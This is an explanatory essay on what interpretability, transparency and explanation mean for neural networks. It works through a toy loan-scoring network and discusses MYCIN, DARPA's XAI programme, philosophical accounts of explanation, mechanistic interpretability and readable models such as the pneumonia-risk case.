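# What it means for a neural network to be interpretable, and how transparency shapes explainable AI

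## How a neural network computes, and why it is hard to follow

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed function. These networks translate text, read medical scans, score loan applications and run chatbots. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers they multiply by, and the people who run the procedure usually cannot tell from those numbers why a given input leads to a given output.

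Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, although researchers define the word in several conflicting ways. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's workings, whether or not anyone understands it. A system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its workings. A transparent network, in which every number is open to inspection, can therefore still be opaque to everyone who inspects it.

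People mostly want to understand a model when it makes a decision about them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan. The applicant may want to know the reasons so they can make a stronger application next time, or contest a decision based on a false premise. A very small loan-scoring network can show how the arithmetic works and why it is hard to follow.

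### Weights, layers and training

The quantities that go into a network are its input variables. A neuron multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. Without the bend in ReLU at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

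The loan network has two input variables, income and debt, both in tens of thousands, and one hidden layer with two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(income − debt)
h2 = ReLU(debt − 2)
score = h1 − h2

The lender approves the loan at a score of 2.5 or more. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, so the inputs are 3 for income and 1 for debt. Then h1 is 2. The sum inside h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The score is 2, so the lender refuses the loan.

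Every step here has a plain meaning. The first neuron computes how far income exceeds debt, and the second computes how far debt exceeds 20,000. The whole network amounts to a lending policy. Up to a debt of 20,000, the applicant's income must exceed the debt by at least 25,000, and each unit of debt above 20,000 counts twice. So an applicant with income 6 and debt 3 gets h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and a score of 2, and is also refused a loan, although income exceeds debt by 30,000. A loan officer could check this policy, defend it, or decide that it is too harsh on people with large debts and large incomes.

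A hand-built network is readable because a person picked the weights. In a working system, developers instead start with random weights and train the network on examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the outputs fall from those answers. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

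Suppose the lender's records include an applicant with income 3 and debt 1 who repaid in full, and the developers want a score of 3 for such people. If the loss is the squared error, the present score of 2 gives a loss of (2 − 3)² = 1. The slope of the loss is −6 for the weight on income in the first neuron, −2 for the weight on debt, and −4 for the weight that carries h1 into the score. The second neuron is at zero for this applicant, so its weights stay where they are. With a step size of 0.01, and leaving the constants alone, the network becomes

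h1 = ReLU(1.06 × income − 0.98 × debt)
score = 1.04 × h1 − h2

and the applicant's score rises to about 2.29. That is an improvement by the developers' own measure. But "income minus debt" was a quantity that people already had a name for, and 1.06 times income minus 0.98 times debt is not quite that quantity any more. After a great many such steps on a great many examples, each weight has the value it has because that value helped to lower the average error. Nobody had any other reason for it.

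### What a transformer adds

Most of the language models behind chatbots are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a form meant for understanding the model rather than running it quickly. Each token enters as a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in, so after any layer the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A final set of weights then turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

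Two kinds of layer take turns. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain neural network) consists of neurons that work much as h1 and h2 do, on one token at a time. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head calculates what fraction of its attention goes to that token and to each earlier one, and then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, in those proportions, to the stream. In symbols, the head adds

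W_O × (sum over j of A_ij × W_V × x_j)

to the stream at token i. Here x_j is the stream at token j, A_ij is the fraction of attention that token i gives to token j, and W_V and W_O are tables of weights that fix what the head picks up and how it writes it down. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of tokens to copy from is separable from the choice of what to copy, which is some help to anyone trying to take a head apart.

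Each of these parts can be understood on its own, but there are a lot of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Lipton's strictest test of a readable model is whether a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. GPT-3 fails this test under any definition of "reasonable", because just reading its weights once, at one per second without sleeping, would take a person more than 5,500 years.

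Patience would not be enough either, because the numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning, unlike those in the loan network's input, where a 1 in the second place means a debt of 10,000. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the stream, replacing each number with a mixture of the others, and adjust the surrounding weights to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no point in asking what any single number in the stream stands for. Individual neurons are more promising, since the bend in their function acts on each one separately, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them have to pass their results through it. Researchers disagree about how so much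 information fits into so few dimensions, and the leading proposal is called superposition.

A trained network is harder to follow than ordinary software because nobody wrote its individual parts for a purpose. Ordinary software can also be enormous, and no single person has read all of a modern operating system. But somebody wrote each part of it to do something, and usually gave the variables descriptive names, so a reader with a question about one part can look at that part or ask its author.

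### Three sources of opacity

In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm that affects them. The reasons are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the most familiar source of opacity. A lender may keep its scoring model secret to protect it from competitors or from applicants who would game it. Burrell's next source is a lack of training in the reader. If the lender gave applicants the three lines of the loan network, most would still not know what ReLU does. Her last source is the scale and form of learned computation, which remains an obstacle even for a trained reader with full access. Burrell's example was a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe a digit by its bars, loops and diagonal strokes, but the network's calculation does not divide the task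 into those pieces, or into any others that people readily recognise.

Publishing a network's weights removes only part of the secrecy, because the weights do not show what the training data was or why the developers chose it. Publication does not help readers without technical training understand the network. It does let outside researchers run experiments that they could not run on a hidden model, but having the weights does not mean they understand them.

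The work of Elhage and colleagues is a fairly clean test of this, because neither of the first two sources, secrecy and ignorance, can account for the difficulty they met. They were specialists at Anthropic, an AI company that trains its own language models, and they could inspect every weight of the models they studied. Even so, they began with transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers. With no layers at all, a transformer amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for example). With one or two attention layers, they could still work out much of what the model did. They reported much less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work, though researchers have made progress since then.

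Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, asks why people call neural networks "black boxes" when every detail of them can be examined. He answers that people lack an understanding of what they can see, and he prefers the term "epistemic opacity". Because understanding varies from person to person, the same system, such as the loan network, can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a customer.

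### The demand for explanation, from MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted computer programs to give reasons well before neural networks were widely used. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program made of if-then rules taken from specialists. One rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

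Its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. The team recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the rule the program was using, written in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, they realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Around the same time, Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued in print that experts could use and improve such a program only if it explained itself in terms they understood. The Stanford group took his argument seriously, and Randall Davis turned the debugging command into two commands, WHY and HOW.

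*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician questions a program using the commands WHY and HOW. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program then prints the rule it is trying to apply. It lists the facts already established about the organism and adds that if the infection did not begin in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the goal one level up, which is to identify the organism. HOW goes down a level and shows the rule used to establish a fact. When the physician asks how the program established the result of the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

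The program could do this because it kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, and because all its rules were built from a library of 60 basic expressions, each with an English template. The record would not have been enough without the templates. A log of every multiplication in GPT-3 would be just as complete, but a physician couldn't use it because GPT-3's parts have no such templates.

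In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. The survey measured what physicians said they wanted, so it doesn't show how they would have used the explanations. Clancey (2019) recalled that MYCIN's developers used its explanations every day when refining its medical models.

MYCIN's explanations were less useful to students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medicine from the program's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight but does not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Often, too, the program asked one question before another because somebody had entered the rules in that order. MYCIN's explanations accurately described what the program had done, but they could not give the medical justification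 because it was not in the program.

The name "explainable AI" came later, when van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* for part of a training game they had helped build for the US Army. After a simulated battle, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon was doing. The researchers cited MYCIN as a model. They worried, among other things, that players who could not follow the soldiers' behaviour would blame the software for defeats caused by their own orders.

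The term "explainable AI" became common through a programme of that name, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. By then, most of the systems that needed explaining had learned from data and had no explicit rules to show. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three approaches: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable internal representations, training models with a more readable structure, and experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. Eleven teams worked on these methods, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

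Gunning and Aha also published a graph showing deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable kind of model, with decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) at the opposite end. They called the graph notional, and it reports no measurements. Any such ranking by type is open to doubt because, as Lipton notes, a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For example, the two-neuron loan network is easier to follow than a tree with ten thousand branches.

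Gunning and Aha judged that summarising the inner workings of early systems such as MYCIN had not explained them sufficiently to users. DARPA therefore wanted experiments comparing users who received full explanations, partial ones or none. It preferred the term "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because its aim was effective explanation and it was interested in the psychology of the people receiving it. Its definition covers systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. A system might meet this definition even if its weights remained unreadable.

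## Definitions of interpretability, explanation and transparency

Under stricter definitions than DARPA's, a system with unreadable weights would be neither explainable nor interpretable. Definitions differ partly because people apply these words to different things. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to what humans are in a position to know.

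Two cases help to compare the definitions. In one, the loan network gave a score of 2 to an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, so the lender refused the loan. In the other, a large language model such as GPT-3 predicts "Obama" after "Barack".

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Lipton sorts existing notions of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. His "transparency" requires understanding as well as access, and it has three levels. Simulatability requires that a person can step through every calculation, a strict test that the loan network passes and GPT-3 fails. Decomposability requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure and holds when people can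 prove, for example, that training will settle on a unique solution even for data they have not yet seen.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. With its hand-picked weights, the loan network is both decomposable and simulatable. Training leaves it simulatable but makes it less decomposable, since the first neuron no longer computes exactly income minus debt. Training is also less predictable than one might expect from such a small network. It changes the second neuron's weights only when an applicant's debt exceeds 20,000, so if the lender's records contain no such applicant, the penalty for large debts keeps its initial value. A large language model has the same problem on a far greater scale, and Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem.

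Lipton is also wary of models with a reputation for clarity. In a linear model, a weighted sum of input variables, each weight seems to show the strength of an association. But in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads a positive weight in isolation could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

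Post hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a model has learned, and similar cases, such as other tumours that the model treats like the one in question. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this way. Nobody can step through a loan officer's brain, and the officer may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. A language model asked why it wrote "Obama" can likewise produce a sensible sentence about a former president. That sentence counts as a post hoc explanation whether or not it describes the computation that produced the name.

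*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The definition mentions no task, but in the paper's account, the task affects both when interpretability is needed and how to measure it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not need to be interpretable, because it has been thoroughly tested and its mistakes have minor consequences. The need arises from what the paper calls incompleteness, where people cannot fully specify what they want from the system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, whereas a lender who wants a fair loan classifier may have no formula for fairness.

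"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes measuring interpretability by having real users do their real work with the explanation, by giving people a simplified task, or by using a formal proxy such as the size of the model. In a simplified task, people might be given the model and an input and asked to predict the output, or asked what would have to change for the output to be different. Most people with some school algebra could do both for a small network that decides loan applications, and could work out, for example, that another 5,000 of income would reverse a refusal. Whether a large language model such as GPT-3 is interpretable depends on who needs the explanation and why, since a doctor at a bedside has minutes to absorb it and a scientist may have days. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-3 and still disagree about whether it is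 interpretable.

### Four accounts of explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition relies on the word "explain", and they concede that there is still no formal definition of explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think that AI researchers have been repeating work already done in the philosophy of science, which has had detailed accounts of explanation since the 1940s. They argue that neural networks already satisfy four of these accounts. Each account has an explanandum (what is explained), an explanans (what explains it) and a process that connects them.

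On the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, that process is a sound deduction with at least one law among its premises. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball will roll across a table from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet near. Similarly, the lender's refusal follows from the applicant's income and debt, the formulas for the two neurons and the rule that the lender approves at 2.5 or more. These formulas resemble laws in that they cover applicants nobody has scored yet and imply what would have happened had the income been higher, although one might object that the formulas of a single network are hardly laws of nature. A statement such as "The lender refused everyone on Tuesday" doesn't imply anything about new applicants or about what would have happened at a higher income.

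Hempel later added the inductive-statistical account for cases where the premises only make the outcome probable. On this account, a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene and the higher rate of breast cancer among people with that mutation together explain her cancer. Erasmus and colleagues apply the account to a system that grades breast density in mammograms and that agreed with experts on 77% of test images. The training procedure and training images together explain why it is usually right. Similarly, a model is likely to predict "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words often appear together in text and training rewards matching such patterns. These explanations don't describe what happened inside the model, however, and an applicant would learn little from being told that similar people are usually refused.

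The other two accounts do refer to what happens inside a system. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the causal processes and interactions that led to it, as when two sound waves meet and cancel each other out. The new mechanist account explains a phenomenon by describing, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce it. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, by describing what ribosomes and RNA do to one another. In the loan network, the entities are two neurons that multiply, add and pass on their results. In the language model, they are embeddings, attention heads and MLP neurons. Mechanists can choose the level of description, from electrical signals in the hardware up to just the relation between input and output, and normally stop at the level their discipline treats as basic.

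Erasmus and colleagues then argue that added complexity does not stop any of these from being explanations. Replacing one law in a deduction with a hundred laws that jointly entail it makes the deduction harder to read, but it is still valid and still contains laws. New statistical facts may raise or lower the probability of the outcome, but the inference remains inductive. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. So if the lender added two million neurons to the loan network, the network's decisions would be exactly as explainable as before. On this view, Gunning and Aha mislabelled the explainability axis of their graph, because accuracy competes with understanding rather than explainability.

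Understanding does depend on complexity, because it depends on the person trying to understand. Erasmus and colleagues draw on recent philosophy of science, in which understanding a thing requires having an explanation of it and also meeting some further condition, such as "grasping" the explanation. In the philosopher Henk de Regt's version, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A loan officer can see in this way that, in the loan network, more debt never helps an applicant and more income never hurts. No one can see GPT-3's characteristic behavior this way by reading its weights.

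### An explanation that nobody can follow

According to Erasmus and colleagues, a refused applicant who received a network's 175 billion weights and a valid deduction of the decision from them would have an explanation, though the applicant could fairly object that they had asked for something else. Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, define explanation relative to an audience, so whether an explanation is good depends on who asked for it and why.

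Erasmus and colleagues reply that their opponents reverse the implication. If understanding requires an explanation, then someone without an explanation cannot understand, but someone who fails to understand may still have an explanation. Students, for example, often repeat a correct explanation before they grasp it. Erasmus and colleagues add that a person can still choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purpose, so context has a role even though it is not part of the definition.

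This is a good answer to the claim that networks have no explanations, but it does little for the applicant. Erasmus and colleagues seem to recognize the difficulty. They reject the view that an explanation is the physical mechanism itself. On that view every existing network would automatically be explainable, which would make their thesis irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI. Nearly the same objection applies to a deduction too long for anyone to read. If it counted as an explanation, a company that promised its customers "an explanation" could keep its promise with an unreadable one. The argument is more useful as a diagnosis, because it implies that people who call networks inexplicable usually have an explanation available and need a better one.

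### Turning one explanation into another

They define interpreting an explanation as deriving a more understandable explanation from it, and they call a network interpretable if someone can do this. They distinguish three pairs of interpretations, and the loan network can illustrate all of them.

An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the explanandum (the statement being explained). For example, "the input (3, 1) yields the output 2" becomes "an applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 falls short of the lender's threshold". A partial interpretation keeps the explanandum and changes something else, for instance by finding a shorter deduction of the same result.

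Interpretations are also global or local. A local interpretation explains only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the absolute value of a number. "It returns the number unchanged" fully explains the network's output for positive inputs. Similarly, the loan network's score is income minus debt for applicants who owe no more than 20,000 and earn at least what they owe. This statement is correct within that range but can mislead applicants outside it. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 30,000 who relied on it would expect a score of 3 and a loan, but the real score is 2.

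Finally, an interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. Using "income minus debt" for all applicants would be an approximation, and one could measure its error by averaging the squared difference between this score and the lender's. An isomorphic interpretation restates the model exactly in a more familiar form. For example, the lender's decisions are equivalent to a small decision tree. Applicants with debt of at most 20,000 are approved when their income exceeds their debt by at least 25,000. Other applicants are approved when their income is at least 5,000 more than twice their debt.

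The choice is harder for large networks. Decision trees can approximate a network to any desired accuracy, but the trees for useful networks tend to be very large, and shrinking them makes them less accurate. An exact translation of GPT-3 into a tree would presumably help nobody. As Erasmus and colleagues point out, someone who understands something in one form may not understand its equivalent in another, just as a reader of English may not understand the same sentence in Hungarian.

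Their framework cannot determine which of two explanations is more understandable, a limit they admit, and they refer to social science for an answer. The best-known source is Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which reviews work by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people ask contrastive questions, which means they want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Their explanations are also selective, giving one or two causes out of many.

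The loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved. A good answer is that their income exceeds their debt by 20,000 and the lender requires 25,000. This answer leaves out the second neuron, which had no effect in this case. The contrast matters more with the language model, because different parts of the model may be responsible for predicting "Obama" rather than another surname and for predicting a surname rather than a verb. A full list of weights does not show which parts are responsible for each.

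Selection also gives some power to whoever chooses what an explanation includes. A lender could mention the applicant's income and leave out the debt, and the explanation would still be short and contrastive. Miller's findings describe the explanations that people find natural, but those explanations may not be true of the model.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Scientists who rely on large programs need to know whether a result comes from nature or from the software. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel considers only the opacity that troubles experts, leaving aside opacity that comes from secrecy or a lack of training. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program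 ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

Each kind of transparency can be missing while the others are present. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew the model they wanted to compute, and ran it in two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that researchers in the field had missed, so until then they had lacked structural transparency. On high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope's electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. A similar problem could arise at the lender. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000 should score 3 and get the loan. If a clerk enters the debt in thousands instead of tens of thousands, as 10 rather than 1, the score is −8, although the formulas and the code are correct.

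Creel also criticises Lipton's simulatability because stepping from one input to one output shows only one path through the program, and a program might have one easy path and thousands of hard ones. Someone who checks the loan network on ten applicants with small debts will never see the second neuron do anything. Lipton may have meant that a person should be able to follow every path, but Creel argues that even this would require knowing how the parts work together.

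She finds that researchers may know how a neural network's training algorithm works, and can in small cases trace every neuron, but still lack functional transparency because they don't know how the trained network arrives at its classification. Users of a commercial chatbot usually lack run transparency as well, because they cannot see the instructions that the company places before their question or the random draw that picks each token from the model's predicted probabilities.

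Her categories also make sense of methods that would otherwise look like failures. LIME, a program that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The diagnostic system never computes this sum, but Creel credits LIME with some functional transparency, for that one decision only. In another of her examples, Google researchers generated images that their network would classify as dumbbells, and found arms attached to the weights. They concluded that the training data might not have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because the images revealed something about that data.

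### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, including Elhage and colleagues, try to break trained networks down into parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A language model itself outputs only probabilities for the next token, while a chatbot is a larger system that draws tokens from those probabilities and may also search the web or run code. An explanation that relies on reading the chatbot's chain of thought (its written reasoning before an answer) is therefore about the system. An "ontic" explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the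 desk describes a chain of causes, but the explanation is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate faster, which pushes them further apart. The general law "All metals expand when heated" does not give these steps. Requiring such steps rules out explanations by general law, correlation or purpose, and so excludes much of what Erasmus and colleagues accept, including the statistical explanation of "Obama". The last word, "falsifiable", means that the explanation makes testable predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*.

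The claim that the loan network's second neuron penalises debts above 20,000 meets all four conditions. It predicts, for example, that switching the neuron off will change nothing for an applicant who owes 10,000, but will raise the output for the applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 30,000 from 2 to 3, changing refusal to approval. A complete record of the network's calculations on one input is also always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They agree with Erasmus and colleagues that such an explanation exists, but think it is rarely a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

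The hardest condition to check is "ontic", because although neurons exist, mechanistic explanations usually refer to features, the properties that a network is supposed to represent internally, and nobody can observe those directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a philosophical argument for the existence of electrons. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and what happens when researchers alter them, it would be a miracle if the features it refers to did not exist. Their companion paper gives reason to be cautious about this argument. Two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that described incompatible mechanisms, so at least one must have been wrong despite looking successful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with further criteria for choosing between explanations, such as simplicity and success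 on new data.

An explanation could also meet all four conditions and still be beyond human comprehension, because the model might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand even in translation. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and say that the field depends on this. They offer no argument for the conjecture and leave the proof to others.

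### Whether anyone needs a definition

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that this matters less than it seems because people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends. A lender, for example, may want to avoid discrimination or justify its decisions. It can check for discrimination by comparing how often it refuses men and women who would have repaid, without examining the network's neurons. Krishnan thinks that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself, and discourages people from looking for others.

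Erasmus and colleagues find this compelling but reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop trying to define the term, especially when researchers keep confusing it with explanation and understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness supports a stronger defence. The lender can test only for faults it has thought of, such as discrimination by sex, but an explanation sometimes reveals others. Krishnan could respond that explanations miss faults too, and that a long record of correct results may justify relying on a system no one understands.

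Her argument works best where people can state and measure the aim, as with refusal rates. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which has too many uses for anyone to list the ways it might go wrong. It is also weaker when the explanation is itself the aim. A scientist may want to know what a model has learned about proteins, and a rejected applicant may want to know the reason for the decision.

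### Simplified explanations

Most explanations that people can follow leave something out, and many are not strictly accurate. LIME's weighted sum is an example. Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because they describe a stand-in that works differently from the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, objects to post hoc explanation partly for this reason.

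Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations of AI systems in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing them to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false of real molecules, but the law still helps students understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. An idealisation can give understanding because it leaves out what makes little difference. John Zerilli reaches a similar conclusion in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). He accepts that explainable AI has put ease of understanding ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism, but argues that this is broadly right.

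The comparison also applies to the loan network. The explanation "Your score is your income minus your debt" is false in general, but it lets an applicant who owes 10,000 understand their refusal. It would seriously mislead an applicant who owes 30,000. Whether the simplification gives understanding depends on whether the person using it knows where it stops working.

Physicists know how far they can trust the ideal gas law. It fails at high pressure, and they have a better theory that explains why. There is usually no better theory for a large language model, and if there were, people would have less need for the simplification. Fleisher and Zerilli are right that a partly false explanation can give understanding, but for a large model, experiments are needed to find out how far each explanation can be trusted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right precision depends on what people want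 to do with an explanation. A rough one may be enough to steer a model but far too imprecise to guarantee that it is safe.

The table compares what the accounts require and how the two examples fare.

| Account | What it requires | Loan network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | A person can simulate the model, knows what its parts mean and understands its training | Meets the first two with hand-picked weights; the result of training depends on the lender's records | Fails all three at full size |
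| Lipton, post hoc explanation | Useful information about a finished model | "Your debt is too high for your income" | A written reason, a picture or similar cases, any of which may not match the computation |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Someone can explain the model to a human in understandable terms | Met for anyone who can follow the algebra | Depends on the person and the task |
| Erasmus and colleagues, explainability | An explanans and a process that leads from it to the output | Met | Met, by a deduction too long to read |
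| Erasmus and colleagues, interpretability | A way to turn that explanation into a more understandable one | Met exactly, by a two-branch decision tree | Met locally or approximately at best |
| Creel | Knowledge of the algorithm, the code or the run | All three, if the lender keeps records of its inputs | Engineers may know the code and the run; the learned algorithm is mostly unknown |
| Miller | A contrastive and selective answer | "You needed a margin of 25,000 and had 20,000" | Possible only after someone specifies the contrast and finds the parts responsible |
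| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanation | Met, neuron by neuron | Met for some parts, if the features are real |
| Krishnan | No definition; state the underlying aim and test for it | Compare refusal rates between groups | Works for aims that people can state and measure |
| Fleisher and Zerilli | A simplification that gives understanding, even if partly false | "Income minus debt", for debts up to 20,000 | Acceptable in principle, but its limits are usually unknown |

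## Models built to be readable

Developers who want a model that people can follow can restrict its form before training, so that any model training produces is one a person can read. They then don't have to explain an unreadable model afterwards. The restriction may exclude a more accurate model, and how much accuracy is lost, if any, depends heavily on the kind of data.

### Sums, trees and curves

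The tightest common restriction is to a linear model:

output = b + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

Here the x's are the input variables, and training chooses only the constant b and the weights. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what makes such a model easy to grasp. One reason is that a given change in an input variable has the same effect on the output for every applicant, so someone who knows the effect for one applicant knows it for all of them.

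Decision trees are readable for a different reason. A tree sorts applicants into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same output, so any single path is easy to follow. But knowing one group's output doesn't help a reader predict another's. Räz adds that only small trees are readable, since a tree that can grow without limit will fit any finite set of data perfectly. A standard tree also tests one input variable at a time. The two-branch tree that matches the loan network splits on income minus debt, which a standard tree could only approximate with a staircase of small splits.

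A generalised additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

output = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

The reader can plot each curve and see what that input variable contributes at every value. The loan network is almost a model of this kind already. If the lender used the score

income − debt − ReLU(debt − 2)

every applicant would get the same decision as before. The curve for income is a straight line, and the curve for debt falls twice as steeply above 20,000. A sum of curves cannot express an interaction, such as a lender's willingness to overlook debt when income is very high. Developers can add a few terms with two input variables each, which a reader can view as heat maps.

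Even a linear model can mislead people who read it correctly. Suppose everyone in the lender's records pays a fifth of their income in tax. Then three formulas give identical scores for all of them: "income", "5 × tax" and "2 × income − 5 × tax". Training could produce any of the three, and a reader who saw the last one might conclude that paying tax makes people worse borrowers. The scores differ only for applicants who pay a different share of their income in tax. An applicant with an income of 40,000 who pays 4,000 in tax would score 40,000, 20,000 or 60,000, depending on the formula.

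Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. The reader of the third formula understands the model but is wrong about the borrowers. Räz accepts Lipton's complaint that linear models depend sensitively on which input variables the developers include, but classes this as a problem with understanding the world. The distinction is fair, though most people who read a weight want to learn about borrowers.

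### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for additive models began with a study in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

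A less accurate system, which learned if-then rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct a network for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting, so they went ahead only with readable models.

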